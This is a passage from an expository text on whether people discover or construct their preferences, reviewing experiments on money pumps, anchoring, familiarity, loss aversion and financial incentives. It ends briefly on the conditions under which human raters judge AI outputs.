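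In Braga's figures, 1 of the 40 people who had lost money to a money pump on either of the first two pairs reversed on the third, compared with 6 of the 43 who had not. Those who lost money had earlier been more prone to reversals, so the difference suggests that they learned from their losses and not just from answering the questions several times.

Joyce Berg and two colleagues found something similar in 1985. Their participants went through six pairs of bets twice. Reversals fell from an average of 2.42 per person to 1.60 in the groups that faced a money pump, but only from 1.89 to 1.68 in the groups that did not. Repetition without feedback also did little in van de Kuilen and Wakker's experiment on the Allais paradox.

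None of this shows that people found out which bet they preferred. As Braga points out, Chu and Chu's participants never had a chance to play the bets, so it made no difference to them which one they really liked.

Later experiments suggest that people take a general rule from such losses. Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Shogren found that people who had been through a money pump also became more consistent in hypothetical choices, including choices about their chances of seeing a grizzly bear. They mainly lowered the prices they put on $ bets. Cherry and Shogren then found similar effects when they described money pumps to people without taking any money from them. Someone who hears about money pumps can work out that it is unwise to put a high price on a long shot, but she is less likely to learn from the description how much she likes long shots.

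Ordinary shoppers seldom get even this lesson. Loomes and colleagues note that outside the laboratory, people rarely meet a transparent money pump except in a confidence trick. A shopper who overpays for a lamp doesn't usually have to swap it for one she prefers and then sell that one back for less.

### A test that separates discovery from shaping

Discovery and shaping both predict stable answers after practice, so researchers have to tell them apart by randomly assigning similar people to different prices and checking whether their valuations converge with practice. The prices must contain no useful information about the item. A high price for an unknown wine, for example, may indicate that the wine is good or could be resold, so someone who raises her bid after seeing the price may be behaving sensibly.

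Tufano therefore mixed equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink, to make a drink that nobody would want to resell. His 200 participants first tasted 30 milliliters. Then, in six rounds of a median-price auction, they stated how much they would have to be paid to drink another 60. Anyone who traded had to drink it immediately, so they learned about both the drink and the market.

In the first round, differences between the 32 markets accounted for 17 percent of the variation in people's answers, close to the 16 percent that chance alone would produce. By the sixth round, they accounted for 57 percent. Answers had become more alike within each market and more different between markets. If each person had been discovering how much they disliked the drink, the share should have stayed near 16 percent.

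Tufano estimates that in each round people closed about 77 percent of the distance to the last price. This figure is probably too high, because someone who asks for an unusually large amount by accident will tend to ask for less next time, whatever the price. The comparison between markets doesn't have this problem. But the experimenters wrote everyone's answers on a blackboard, so people may have been copying one another rather than following the price.

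Tufano also tried an arbitrary anchor, asking people before the first round whether they would take another drink for 5 pence, 25 pence or £1.25. It made no significant difference, whereas Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had reported in 2003 that arbitrary anchors continued to affect valuations in repeated markets.

#### Prices with no information in them

Isoni and colleagues ran their experiment on computers and showed people only the market price. In one part of the experiment, 204 students sold a lottery ticket with a 95 percent chance of paying £1 and a 5 percent chance of paying £50, over eight rounds. Before the first round, they guessed what the price would be in another group by choosing from a list of price ranges. For half of the students, the list began with "£20 or more" and its middle range was about £10 to £15. For the others, it began with £1 to £2 and its middle range was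 about £3 to £4.

The list should not affect what a ticket is worth, but the median asking price in the first round was £10.05 among students who saw the high list and £5.40 among those who saw the low one. Average market prices started at £10.19 and £6.90. After eight rounds of trading they had fallen to £6.33 and £4.38, which reduced the difference between the two groups' market prices by about 40 percent.

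Another part of the experiment used prices that the market produced. Some students had a poor ticket, with an 80 percent chance of £2 and a 20 percent chance of £9, and traded alongside people with much better tickets. Nobody knew what the others had. This mixture kept the price between £7 and £9, so owners of the poor ticket nearly always sold at an excellent price. Asking for too much cost them almost nothing, so market discipline could hardly affect them. Over eight rounds, their average ask rose from £4.64 to £5.67. In a control group where everyone had the poor ticket, the average ask fell from £4.25 to £3.83.

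Isoni and colleagues then put the owners of poor tickets together, so that asking for too much could prevent a sale. Their asks dropped slightly before they had seen a single new price, which suggests they sensed that their asks had drifted too high. The market price then fell from £5.53 to £4.42 over eight rounds, but was still above the £3.68 that the control group had reached. Students with a good ticket showed the reverse pattern. Low prices pulled their asks down, and a smaller difference remained at the end. These remaining differences are only just statistically significant, so a longer market might have removed them.

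Isoni and colleagues suggest that each person has a rough range of values in mind. Someone may be sure that a ticket is worth between £3.50 and £4.50 to her, but unable to say more. She will regret keeping it if the price was £5 and regret selling it for £3. At £4 she has no clear reason to regret either, so market discipline stops and the prices she has seen can determine where in the range she settles. This account fits the results better than pure discovery, under which the prices should have come together, or pure construction, under which market discipline would have had nothing to pull students back towards.

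Asking the seller again would not reveal this. In the invented example, her price drifted from £2 to £6.84, and she would give almost the same answer in round seven.

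## Familiarity with the thing being judged

The auctions that most clearly show prices shaping people's valuations used a vinegar drink and unusual lottery tickets, which few people would have priced before. But in List and Shogren's sandwich auctions, past prices had no effect on bidders who knew more about the sandwiches. Perhaps prices shape valuations mainly when people know little about what they are pricing.

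There are several ways to know a thing, however. A woman who reads car magazines knows the category. Her neighbor, who has driven the same sedan for ten years, knows one car. A man who has bought a dozen used cars has practice in choosing them. Researchers can easily study one of these kinds of familiarity and draw conclusions about another. Park and Lessig, in *Familiarity and Its Impact on Consumer Decision Biases and Heuristics*, add that researchers can measure familiarity either by what a person knows about a product or by what she thinks she knows, which may be a lot more.

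### How familiarity could steady a preference

A person may simply remember whether she likes a familiar thing. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, argue that memories largely determine what people like and how they choose. Someone who drinks the same coffee every morning can recall that she likes it, however a researcher words the question. But her memory may not tell her what she would pay for the coffee or what she would accept to give it up, because she may never have considered either question. This could be why Knetsch's students showed an endowment effect for mugs and chocolate, even though they had known both all their lives.

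Familiarity can also teach people which trade-offs they prefer. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes two parents shopping for a stroller. The first-time father notices that some strollers are heavier, but he doesn't know whether a heavy one will be stable or just clumsy, or how much weight matters compared with price. The experienced mother has pushed a heavy stroller and looks only at light ones. A display that emphasized weight or price would probably influence him more than her.

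Coupey and colleagues studied trade-offs by comparing choice with matching, in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. Suppose a 700-watt microwave costs $200, and a shopper says a 1,000-watt one would be equally attractive at $320. If she then chooses the 1,000-watt one at $380, she has reversed her preference. (The prices are invented.) In their third study, the researchers tested whether such reversals occur because familiarity and the form of the question together change the weight people give to each attribute. If so, an experiment with unfamiliar products may be a poor guide to how people judge familiar ones.

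A third benefit of familiarity is that it gives people a vocabulary for differences. Someone who can call a wine "dry" or "oaky" can more easily work out what she liked about the last bottle. In *Consumption Vocabulary and Preference Formation*, West, Brown and Hoch (1996) describe two experiments in which people given such a vocabulary had better-defined and more consistent preferences than people who were not. They argue that people without one need much more experience to understand their own preferences and may never fully do so. But a vocabulary might also create part of the preference. If a tasting sheet lists sweetness and smoke but leaves out bitterness, people may answer consistently because they are all attending to sweetness and smoke.

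### What hard choices teach

Hoeffler and Ariely ran three experiments to find out which kinds of experience make preferences more stable. The first used unpleasant noises, since people were unlikely to have a view on them already. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points, and the points determined most of what the 84 students earned. The students began with 20 trials of one of four kinds:

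- Some only read descriptions of the noises.
- Some read the descriptions and heard the noises.
- Some made easy choices between two noises that differed only in points, and heard the one they chose.
- Some made hard choices, such as whether to put up with a louder noise for more points, and heard the one they chose.

All the students then made 45 choices among ten new noises, hearing each one they picked, and divided 100 points among the ten to show their preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often the choices contradicted these final ratings. Among students who had started by hearing noises without choosing, contradictions fell from 35 percent of the early choices to 21 percent of the last ones. Random choices would contradict the ratings about half the time. The fall was statistically significant in every group except the one that had started with hard choices.

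Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices stabilize preferences fastest, so those students had less left to learn. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the groups they had planned to compare.

The difference in confidence was much clearer. Students showed how sure they were of each choice by moving a marker along a scale. Those who had started with easy choices were the surest, and those who had started with hard choices were the least sure. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that the students who started with easy choices had mistaken the ease of the task for knowledge of their own tastes. Students who had only listened to the noises also started out confident, but became less so once they had to choose.

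The second experiment measured only confidence. Of 182 students, half chose between two products, such as bicycles or televisions, and half just read about them. All then said how important each attribute was and gave a range around their answer. The ranges were somewhat narrower for the students who had chosen (p = 0.055). Given the first experiment, a narrow range is weak evidence of a stable preference.

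In the third experiment, 39 students chose from sets of three microwaves twelve times, then rated all six microwaves in the study. They became faster and surer of what mattered to them, and the share of choices that contradicted their ratings fell from 60 percent in the first half to 49 percent in the second. Random choices would contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the students were still far from consistent. They also made the later choices closer in time to the ratings, so those choices would have matched the ratings better even if the students' tastes had kept drifting throughout the session. Hoeffler and Ariely could have checked for drift by asking for the ratings again a week later.

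### A card pack and a jar of peanuts

Researchers have used sportscard shows to compare people with different amounts of experience, and goods that are more or less commonly traded there. In *Anchors Away*, Alevy, Landry and List (2008) gave each of 187 professional dealers and ordinary visitors in Virginia either an unopened pack of football cards or a large jar of peanuts. Each person wrote down the last three digits of their social security number and read them as a price, so that 462 became $4.62. The researchers asked whether the person would sell at that price, then used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism to find the lowest price they would accept. A coin toss decided which answer counted.

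The digits contain no information about cards or peanuts, so they shouldn't affect the asking price. The table compares people with digits below the median to people with digits above it.

| Group | Average ask, low digits | Average ask, high digits | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors, card pack (32) | $3.64 | $3.69 | 0.96 |
| Dealers, card pack (32) | $3.97 | $3.62 | 0.67 |
| Visitors, peanuts (73) | $4.02 | $4.54 | 0.30 |
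| Dealers, peanuts (46) | $5.50 | $5.36 | 0.87 |

Only the visitors with peanuts asked noticeably more after seeing a high number, and this difference could easily be due to chance. The difference grew to 84 cents (p = 0.09) when Alevy and colleagues left out people who had contradicted themselves, for example by agreeing to sell at $3 and then asking for $4. The 2015 version, *Field Experiments on the Anchoring of Economic Valuations*, concludes that anchors can affect some consumers in novel situations, but finds no evidence that they affect experienced people.

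The experiment provides little evidence about familiarity with the object, because visitors to a card show know what peanuts are. They didn't expect to sell any there, whereas dealers are used to strange offers. If the peanut result is real, it suggests that practice with a kind of choice matters even when people are familiar with the good.

It is also unclear whether the digits really affected visitors' asking prices differently for the two goods. The high digits raised asking prices by 52 cents for peanuts and 5 cents for cards. That 47-cent difference is smaller than its standard error, which is roughly 74 cents, judging from the spread of the prices.

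Asking for selling prices may have weakened the anchor's effect on everyone. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes a laboratory replication that did not find the very strong effects Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in 2003. The researchers who ran it note that Itamar Simonson and Aimee Drolet also used social security numbers and found no effect on selling prices, but a moderate one on what people would pay. The anchor might therefore have had little effect on the visitors even if they had never seen a card pack before.

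The clearest sign of an effect came from the 14 people who had been in the sportscard market for a year or less. Those with high digits asked for $6.00 on average, while those with low digits asked for $4.49 (p = 0.083). This group is tiny, and Alevy and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a formal result.

In the second experiment, 240 people traded a card that was worthless apart from the values the experimenters had assigned. The first trade averaged $17.70 when the experimenters announced that the first sale in an earlier session was at $18, and $9.50 when they announced $9. By the fifth period, average prices were $13.80 and $13.50, respectively. The traders had learned what the card would sell for, but because its values were assigned, they never had to work out how much they liked it.

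### Car buyers who know about fuel economy

In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) measured loss aversion in five samples totaling 17,720 people. Four were samples of American households, which together included more than 3,000 millionaires. The fifth was 360 people in Austria, Germany and Switzerland who had recently bought a mid-sized family car.

The researchers measured the car buyers' loss aversion in three ways. The first was a series of coin tosses in which the buyer would win €6 or lose an amount between €2 and €7. Dividing 6 by the smallest loss a buyer refused gives her loss aversion, λ, so someone who would risk €2 but not €3 has a λ of 2. The second was the ratio of each buyer's WTA to her WTP for a metal model car, which she could actually buy or sell. The third was the same ratio for changes in a real car's safety, comfort, fuel economy and navigation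 system.

Across the studies, people with more knowledge and experience were less loss-averse, but even the most knowledgeable were loss-averse on average. Among the car buyers, the effect was limited to the features they knew about. Those who knew more about fuel economy, for example, were less loss-averse about it but not about comfort.

Mrkva and colleagues think this happens because people construct preferences more when they know less. Someone considering a loss tends to think first of reasons to keep what she has, and these make it harder to think of reasons to give it up. A person with well-organized knowledge should have less trouble recalling both. If loss aversion came from a feeling of ownership, we might expect years of driving to increase it.

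The researchers did not assign knowledge to anyone, so people who knew more may have differed in other ways. A general trait, such as being careful with money, probably doesn't explain the car buyers' results, because it should affect all four attributes. Knowledge of prices is a more likely explanation. A buyer who knows that a navigation system costs €800 might name about €800 both as the price she would pay and as the price she would accept. Her λ would then be close to 1, even if she had no idea how much she would enjoy using the system.

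Older people were more loss-averse, even though they have usually had more time to gain experience. Mrkva and colleagues suggest that this is because older people give more weight to whatever they think of first. How experience is related to loss aversion also seems to depend on the kind of experience. The Dutch restaurant owners who had been in business longer were more loss-averse, but people learn different things from running a restaurant in a risky industry than from comparing cars.

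### Beaches and corals

Economists who put a value on nature often have to ask about things their respondents have never seen. Czajkowski, Hanley and LaRiviere (2012), in *The Effects of Experience on Preference Uncertainty*, model what experience should do to the answers. They assume that a person has a fixed liking for a good but learns about it only from experiences that vary by chance. A wonderful day at a beach might be due to the beach or to the weather, so she needs several visits to find out. If her uncertainty starts with a variance of 1 and the chance variation between visits also has a variance of 1, her remaining uncertainty after *K* visits is

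1/(1 + *K*).

It falls to one half after one visit and one quarter after three. Her estimate may rise or fall, but she should become more certain of it.

To see this in survey data, suppose she chooses between two plans for a beach, and that plan A is better for her by an amount *D*. In a simple version of the model, she picks A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−σ*D*)).

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula for raters, with an added factor σ that is larger when choices are less random. If *D* is 1, she picks A 73 percent of the time when σ is 1 and 88 percent when σ is 2. Czajkowski and colleagues estimated a more complex model from surveys about two public or partly public goods. People with more experience made less random choices, as the model predicts, and also differed less in how random their choices were.

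This doesn't test whether people have a fixed liking to discover, because the model assumes they do. Someone who constructs every answer but always uses the same rule will also have a high σ.

LaRiviere, Czajkowski and colleagues compared experience with knowledge in a working paper, *Effects of Experience, Knowledge and Signals on Willingness to Pay* (2014). They asked visitors to beaches in Northern Ireland about cleaner beaches and water, and counted their visits over the past year. They also asked Norwegians about protecting cold-water corals. These corals mostly live more than 200 meters down, where hardly anyone can visit them, so the survey described them and then gave people a short quiz. Frequent beach visitors and people with high quiz scores both chose less randomly and were willing to pay more for an improvement. However, people who love beaches go to them more often, so the visits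 may not have caused the higher willingness to pay.

The coral survey also included an experiment in which the researchers told some people, chosen at random, how they had done on the quiz before asking what they would pay. The published paper, *The value of familiarity* (2014), reports that this raised the amount well-informed people would pay by $85 to $129. The working paper reports that it had no such effect on people who knew less.

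Hearing their scores changed people's answers considerably, although the reserve was the same and they had learned nothing new about it or about corals. If well-informed respondents had already settled on a value for the reserve, a good score should hardly have changed it, so the result fits preference construction well. A defender of Plott could answer that someone who isn't sure she has understood what a reserve would protect has good reason to offer less, and that a high score removes her doubt.

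It is hard to ask people what something unfamiliar is worth without influencing them. A researcher has to explain what a cold-water coral is before asking people to value it. LaRiviere and colleagues compare this to measuring demand for a product after giving people a free sample.

### Confidence and first experiences

People who know a product well often feel sure of what they like, but this feeling is not a reliable sign of a settled preference. The students who began with easy choices were the surest but not the most consistent. Sela and Simonson (2025) argue in *The feeling of preference* that people can feel that they have a preference, or ought to be able to form one, before they have evaluated any of the options. People with this feeling tend to treat a choice as a way of expressing themselves, while people without it are more likely to hedge or put off the decision.

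Measuring confidence also gives different results from other tests of whether a choice is a good one. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of identifying choices that people could improve: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether they behave the same way in a related task where that behavior is clearly a mistake. In experiments on risky choice, the three methods identified different choices.

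Even people who are confident and consistent may have formed their preferences by accident. The mother who wants a light stroller had trouble with a heavy one. Had her first stroller been light and flimsy, she might have decided that sturdiness mattered most and looked only at heavy models. Either way, she would know what she wanted and would never try the kind of stroller that might change her mind. Hoch (2002), in *Product experience is seductive*, points out that experience isn't designed to teach, and that much of what people learn from it is incidental.

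The same thing may happen in whole markets. Ivory Soap led its market in 1923 and still led it in 1983. *Consumer Preference Formation and Pioneering Advantage* argues that early brands can keep such a lead because consumers learn what to want from them. People who have known only one soap may come to judge every other soap by how much it resembles the first. A later brand would then find it hard to catch up, even if consumers could switch freely and nothing stopped it from copying the first. Advertising and wide distribution could also keep an old brand in the lead, so market shares alone don't establish that learned preferences are the reason.

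Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish a change in taste from the growing consistency of preferences in their experiments. Most people dislike their first sip of beer, start with light, sweet beers, and later come to prefer bitter ones. They now want something different, rather than having a more accurate version of their original preference, so it is hard to say that a beginner who turned down a bitter beer made a mistake.

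Tastes can therefore be constructed and still be stable, as *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) also argues. Researchers could adapt Tufano's test to first experiences by randomly assigning beginners to start with different brands, then giving everyone the same long experience of all of them. If people had learned what to want from their first brand, the groups' preferences should still differ at the end, and everyone might be equally sure of their answers.

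## Higher stakes and real payment

Economists have often suspected that people would give more consistent answers if the answers mattered to them. A student who judges strollers in an experiment doesn't have to live with the choice, as a parent who buys one does. Higher stakes could make answers more consistent in two ways.

Higher stakes can make people think harder because a mistake has worse consequences, but this helps only if harder thinking can improve the answer. Stakes can also make the consequences of an answer real. Someone who says she would buy a $50 juicer gives up nothing unless the researcher then asks for the $50. Either effect can occur without the other, since a person may think hard about an imaginary bet because she likes puzzles, or accept a real one on a whim. Money is unlikely to have either effect unless it depends on the answer, and this applies to raters' pay as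 well.

### When effort improves an answer

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviews 74 studies that varied how much people earned for doing well. It compares thinking to factory production, with mental effort as the labor and a person's knowledge and skill as the capital. The task determines how much of each she needs. Pay can increase effort immediately, but knowledge and skill build up over days or years, and most experiments last one to three hours.

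Pay should therefore help most with tasks that need only attention. In one of the studies, people learned a list of 28 checks that auditors look for. Those who earned 10 cents for each item they remembered worked about three minutes longer than people on a flat fee and recalled 12.0 items instead of 9.8. When people only had to recognize the items on a new list, pay made almost no difference (16.3 against 15.8). In another study, people had a simple formula for predicting which students would win honors. Those who earned money for accuracy tended to abandon the formula for their own judgment, and did worse.

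The most common result was no change in average performance. When pay had an effect, it was usually because people began to earn a little for good answers instead of nothing. Raising a modest payment further was less likely to help.

However, pay often made answers less scattered. In one experiment, higher pay halved the spread of the prices people stated under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism but did not change the average. People may have become surer of what they wanted, or fewer of them may have answered carelessly. Less scatter would not stop a cue from raising everyone's price by a dollar. In an experiment on gambles that Camerer published in 1989, real payment did not significantly affect test-retest consistency, the extent to which people give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

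### Preference reversals for real money

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) gives the full results of the casino experiment. The 44 players, including seven Las Vegas dealers, used their own money. Besides ten pairs of good bets, they faced ten pairs of bad ones in which the wins and losses were swapped. One bad $ bet offered 10 chances in 12 of winning 5 chips and 2 chances in 12 of losing 79. Players stated how much they would pay to avoid such a bet.

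Players offered too much to avoid the bad $ bets, apparently because they focused on the big loss. They often chose a bad $ bet over a bad P bet, then offered more to avoid the $ bet. A desire to gamble doesn't explain these high offers. Gamblers may ask too much for a good bet because they would rather play it than sell it, but the same desire should make them offer too little to get out of a bad one.

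| | Usual reversal | Opposite reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Good bets | 81% (185 of 229) | 10% (25 of 255) |
| Bad bets | 76% (85 of 112) | 20% (46 of 236) |

Lichtenstein and Slovic conclude that the problem is how people process information, not their motivation. But mistakes in this game cost players little. Players could make each chip worth up to $5, but nobody chose more than 25 cents, and in 32 of the 53 completed games a chip was worth 5 cents. A player who priced every bet at its average payoff could expect to earn 2 chips more per bet than someone who asked so much that she never sold. With 5-cent chips, even the most extreme overpricing cost about 10 cents a bet. Players could lose real money, and one lost $82.75, but they had little to gain by working out better prices.

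The casino study also had no comparison group playing for imaginary money. Grether and Plott (1979) included one in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. They ran their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", and Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. According to Braga, one group earned a flat $7 whatever they answered, while in the other group the experimenters picked one of each person's decisions at random and carried it out for real. Among people who chose the P bet, 56 percent of the flat-fee group put a higher price on the $ bet, compared with 70 percent of the group playing for money. In a further experiment, they tested whether people were bargaining out of habit by asking for the sum that was exactly as good as the bet, instead of a selling price. This made little difference.

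The higher rate in the paid group doesn't necessarily mean that more people were inconsistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 unpaid people choose the P bet and 28 of them reverse, a rate of 56 percent. If only 40 of 100 paid people choose the P bet and 28 of them reverse, the rate is 70 percent, although the number of inconsistent people is the same. The safer conclusion is that payment did not remove the reversals.

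Others suspected that Grether and Plott had paid too little. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel multiplied the sums by 100 in play money, which people exchanged at the end for a share of 2,000 Swiss francs. The reversal rate was 45 percent, compared with 67 percent for the same bets in Grether and Plott's experiment, but the people and the rules were different. Robert Reilly put $4 in cash on each person's desk at the start, so that losses would feel real. Reversals seem to have become less common, but he also changed other things. Reilly also found that telling people the average payoff of each bet significantly reduced reversals, though they remained frequent. In Camerer and Hogarth's terms, this information added to people's capital (their knowledge), whereas higher pay is meant to increase their labor (their effort).

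#### Varying pay and practice together

In the repeated auctions that Cox and Grether (1996) describe in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, pay varied as well as practice. At the higher of their two pay levels, people earned about $60 on average for an hour and a half. Camerer and Hogarth list how often people made the usual reversal in the first round, under three ways of setting a price:

| | No pay for performance | Lower pay | Higher pay |
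|---|---|---|---|
| Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism | 60% | 73% | 46% |
| Second-price auction | 37% | 76% | 73% |
| Clock auction | 93% | 79% | 47% |

With pay, preference reversals became rarer in the clock auction, in which the price falls step by step, but more common in the second-price auction. By the fifth round of the second-price auction, the reversal rate was zero among people who earned nothing for performance, but 29 and 27 percent at the two pay levels. In the clock auction, practice eliminated the usual pattern only among people who were playing for money. At least one of the groups was very small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, if stakes reliably brought out a preference people already had, the effect of pay should not change direction with the type of auction.

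Paying people more did not easily remove other anomalies either. Camerer and Hogarth wrote in 1999 that no replicated study had found an anomaly at low stakes that was replaced by rational choice at high stakes.

### A month's income for a correct answer

Few of the studies in that review offered sums that were large relative to a participant's monthly income. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) could afford to do so in *Cognitive Biases* because they worked with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions of another type with a bonus for a correct answer to one of them, picked at random. The bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) in some sessions and 13,000 shillings (108 percent of the median student's monthly income) in others.

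The questions tested four well-known biases. Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is to begin with. One problem concerned a cancer that 10 in every 1,000 women have. A scan detects 8 of the 10 but also gives a false alarm to 95 of the other 990 women, so a woman with a positive result has the cancer with probability

8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 7.8%.

Most people give a much higher figure. The Wason task asks which of four cards a person must turn over to check a rule, such as "every card with an even number is green on the back". The cognitive reflection test has questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Enke and colleagues gave the first two problems in an abstract form and a more intuitive one.

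| Task | Increase in time spent | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection test | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, intuitive | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| Wason task, abstract | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Wason task, intuitive | 28% | 59% | 62% |

The fourth bias was anchoring. Students compared a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the sun to Jupiter, with a number they knew to be arbitrary, and then estimated the quantity. Those who saw 80 or 81 gave estimates about 30 higher than those who saw 19 or 20, and the large bonus did not reduce the difference.

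Across all tasks, students spent 39 percent longer on a question when the large bonus was available, so they clearly cared about the money. But only the improvement on the cognitive reflection test was statistically significant. A little checking should also help most on that test, because a student who adds up a 10-shilling ball and a 110-shilling bat gets 120, which doesn't match the total given in the question. Checking is much less useful to someone who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result. The 68 researchers and students whom Enke and colleagues asked for predictions had expected the large bonus to raise performance by about a quarter.

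Enke and colleagues chose these questions because they all have correct answers, and avoided biases that depend on preferences. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about preference construction. A person doesn't need to know probability theory to decide whether she likes a lamp, so effort might help her more than it helped the students. But if she has no settled view of the lamp to discover, the chance to earn a month's income may just make her construct her answer more carefully.

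### Losses of €10 and losses of €2,000

A change in people's answers is also harder to interpret when the question is about preferences. Someone can bet on a coin toss for pocket money but not for her rent without being inconsistent. In one of Ert and Erev's experiments, 78 percent of people would refuse an even chance of winning or losing 100 shekels (about $30), but only 52 percent would refuse the same bet for 10 shekels. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) lists large numerical payoffs among six features of experiments that make people's choices look more loss-averse.

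Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, argue that refusing such bets is an unreliable measure of loss aversion. Someone may dislike losses but give more weight to an even chance of winning than to an even chance of losing. She might then accept a bet that a loss-averse person should refuse. They therefore measure loss aversion in a way that removes these weights:

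1. Find the loss *L* that would make a person indifferent between doing nothing and an even chance of winning *G* or losing *L*.
2. Find the certain gain *x* that she likes as much as an even chance of *G* or nothing.
3. Find the certain loss *y* that she dislikes as much as an even chance of losing *L* or nothing.

Let *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ be the weights she gives to an even chance of a gain and of a loss, and let *U* be her utility. The three steps give

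*w*⁺*U*(*G*) + *w*⁻*U*(−*L*) = 0, *U*(*x*) = *w*⁺*U*(*G*), and *U*(−*y*) = *w*⁻*U*(−*L*).

It follows that *U*(*x*) = −*U*(−*y*), so gaining *x* is as good for her as losing *y* is bad, whatever the weights are. If her utility is close to a straight line on each side of zero, her loss aversion coefficient λ is *x*/*y*. For example, someone with an *x* of €800 and a *y* of €600 would have a λ of about 1.33.

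The researchers used this method with 266 students in Rotterdam. The starting gain *G* was €2,000 for some students and €10 for others, and all the other sums differed by the same factor of 200. Estimates of λ ranged from 1.25 to 1.45. Loss aversion was slightly lower for the small sums, but the difference was usually not statistically significant.

However, every sum at stake was imaginary. Each student received €10 for taking part and could not lose anything, because it is hard to recruit people for an experiment in which they might lose €2,000. The study therefore shows that loss aversion hardly changes with the size of the sums people imagine, but not what would happen if they had to pay.

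Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, repeated the tasks that Mrkva and colleagues had used. They found loss aversion with the original format, in which the losses appeared in increasing order and differed in size from the gains. They argue that it is absent for small losses once such features are removed. If so, those tasks partly measured a response to the layout of the questions, as preference construction would predict. In surveys of 3,000 Americans with real money at stake, Wang, Camerer and colleagues found that about half would accept gambles that included a loss and had a negative average payoff. Real payment therefore doesn't make most people loss-averse. But a settled attitude to losses could be either strong or weak, so the size of λ alone is little evidence of whether people construct their preferences.

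### Saying one would pay, and paying

Real payment has a much clearer effect on whether people choose to buy. In an experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, researchers offered people a juicer, chocolate or a calculator. When the question was hypothetical, 31 percent said they would buy, but only 9 percent bought when they had to pay.

The gap is usually smaller than this. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) combined 77 studies and found an average gap of 21 percent between hypothetical and real willingness to pay. The gap was larger for expensive products and specialty goods. It was also larger when researchers inferred people's valuations indirectly than when they asked for them directly, although marketing researchers had generally assumed the opposite. The gap seems to be larger in surveys that value public goods, among other things.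 *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, an analysis of 87 valuation studies, found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of two. Warning people beforehand that they might overstate, or adjusting for how certain they were, reduced the exaggeration.

Such gaps can arise even when preferences are not constructed. A woman who knows that a juicer is worth $20 to her may say $30 to please the interviewer, but tell the truth when she has to pay. Camerer and Hogarth interpret many effects of financial incentives this way. People present themselves as more generous and more willing to take risks when it costs them nothing, and they do this less when real money is involved.

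To find out whether real payment reduces construction, researchers have to vary both payment and an irrelevant cue. Suppose people say they would pay $10 for a lamp after seeing an irrelevant low number, and $15 after seeing a high one. If real payment lowers these figures to $8 and $13, it has corrected a $2 exaggeration, but the irrelevant number still makes a $5 difference. Only a smaller difference would suggest that stakes had weakened construction. Grether and Plott varied both payment and an irrelevant cue, the form of the question, but most comparisons of real and hypothetical prices do not vary such a cue.

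Real payment doesn't generally eliminate the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay either. Rotteveel and colleagues note that earlier studies found substantial gaps in both real and hypothetical transactions. A gap also appeared in the Indian share lotteries, but everyone in them had real money at stake, so we can't tell how large it would have been otherwise.

### Stakes without practice or feedback

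Grether and Plott, and Enke and colleagues, came closest to changing stakes alone. They gave people little practice and no useful feedback between answers, and higher stakes did little to make the answers more consistent or correct. This counts against the simple idea that people know what they want and will say so if they are paid enough. It doesn't refute Plott's later hypothesis, which also calls for practice and feedback.

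Practice can sometimes replace pay. Camerer and Hogarth guess that one session of experience typically improves performance about as much as doubling or tripling the incentives, and some of the studies they cite imply that it matches a much larger increase. In a market experiment by Jamal and Sunder, pay brought prices closer to the predicted level only when the traders were inexperienced. By contrast, Camerer and Hogarth expect feedback and pay to make each other more effective. Much of this evidence comes from tasks where theory or the experimenter determines the best answer, so it may not apply to tastes.

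Other experiments mix these influences. In a money pump, people lose money and see their own inconsistency at once. In List's trading experiment, the people who earned rewards also got months of practice, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

Stakes may also work by giving people a reason to learn. A couple about to buy a house may spend months visiting houses, reading surveys and asking friends what they regret. Camerer and Hogarth warn that short experiments could understate the effect of incentives because participants have no time to build up knowledge and skill. Researchers could test this by having people make choices over several weeks, randomly assigning them to real or imaginary stakes and, separately, to feedback or no feedback. At the end, everyone would face new choices for the same real stakes. If earlier real stakes made people more consistent only when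 they had also had feedback, the stakes would have worked by helping them learn.

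## The conditions under which people rate AI outputs

Raters' pay usually doesn't depend on which of two answers they pick, so they have little financial reason to work out which one they prefer. Their practice, familiarity and feedback vary widely between projects.

### One rating task from start to finish

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of more than 40,000 comparisons collected at NVIDIA and includes the guidelines the raters followed. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part through two contractors, Scale AI and Translated.

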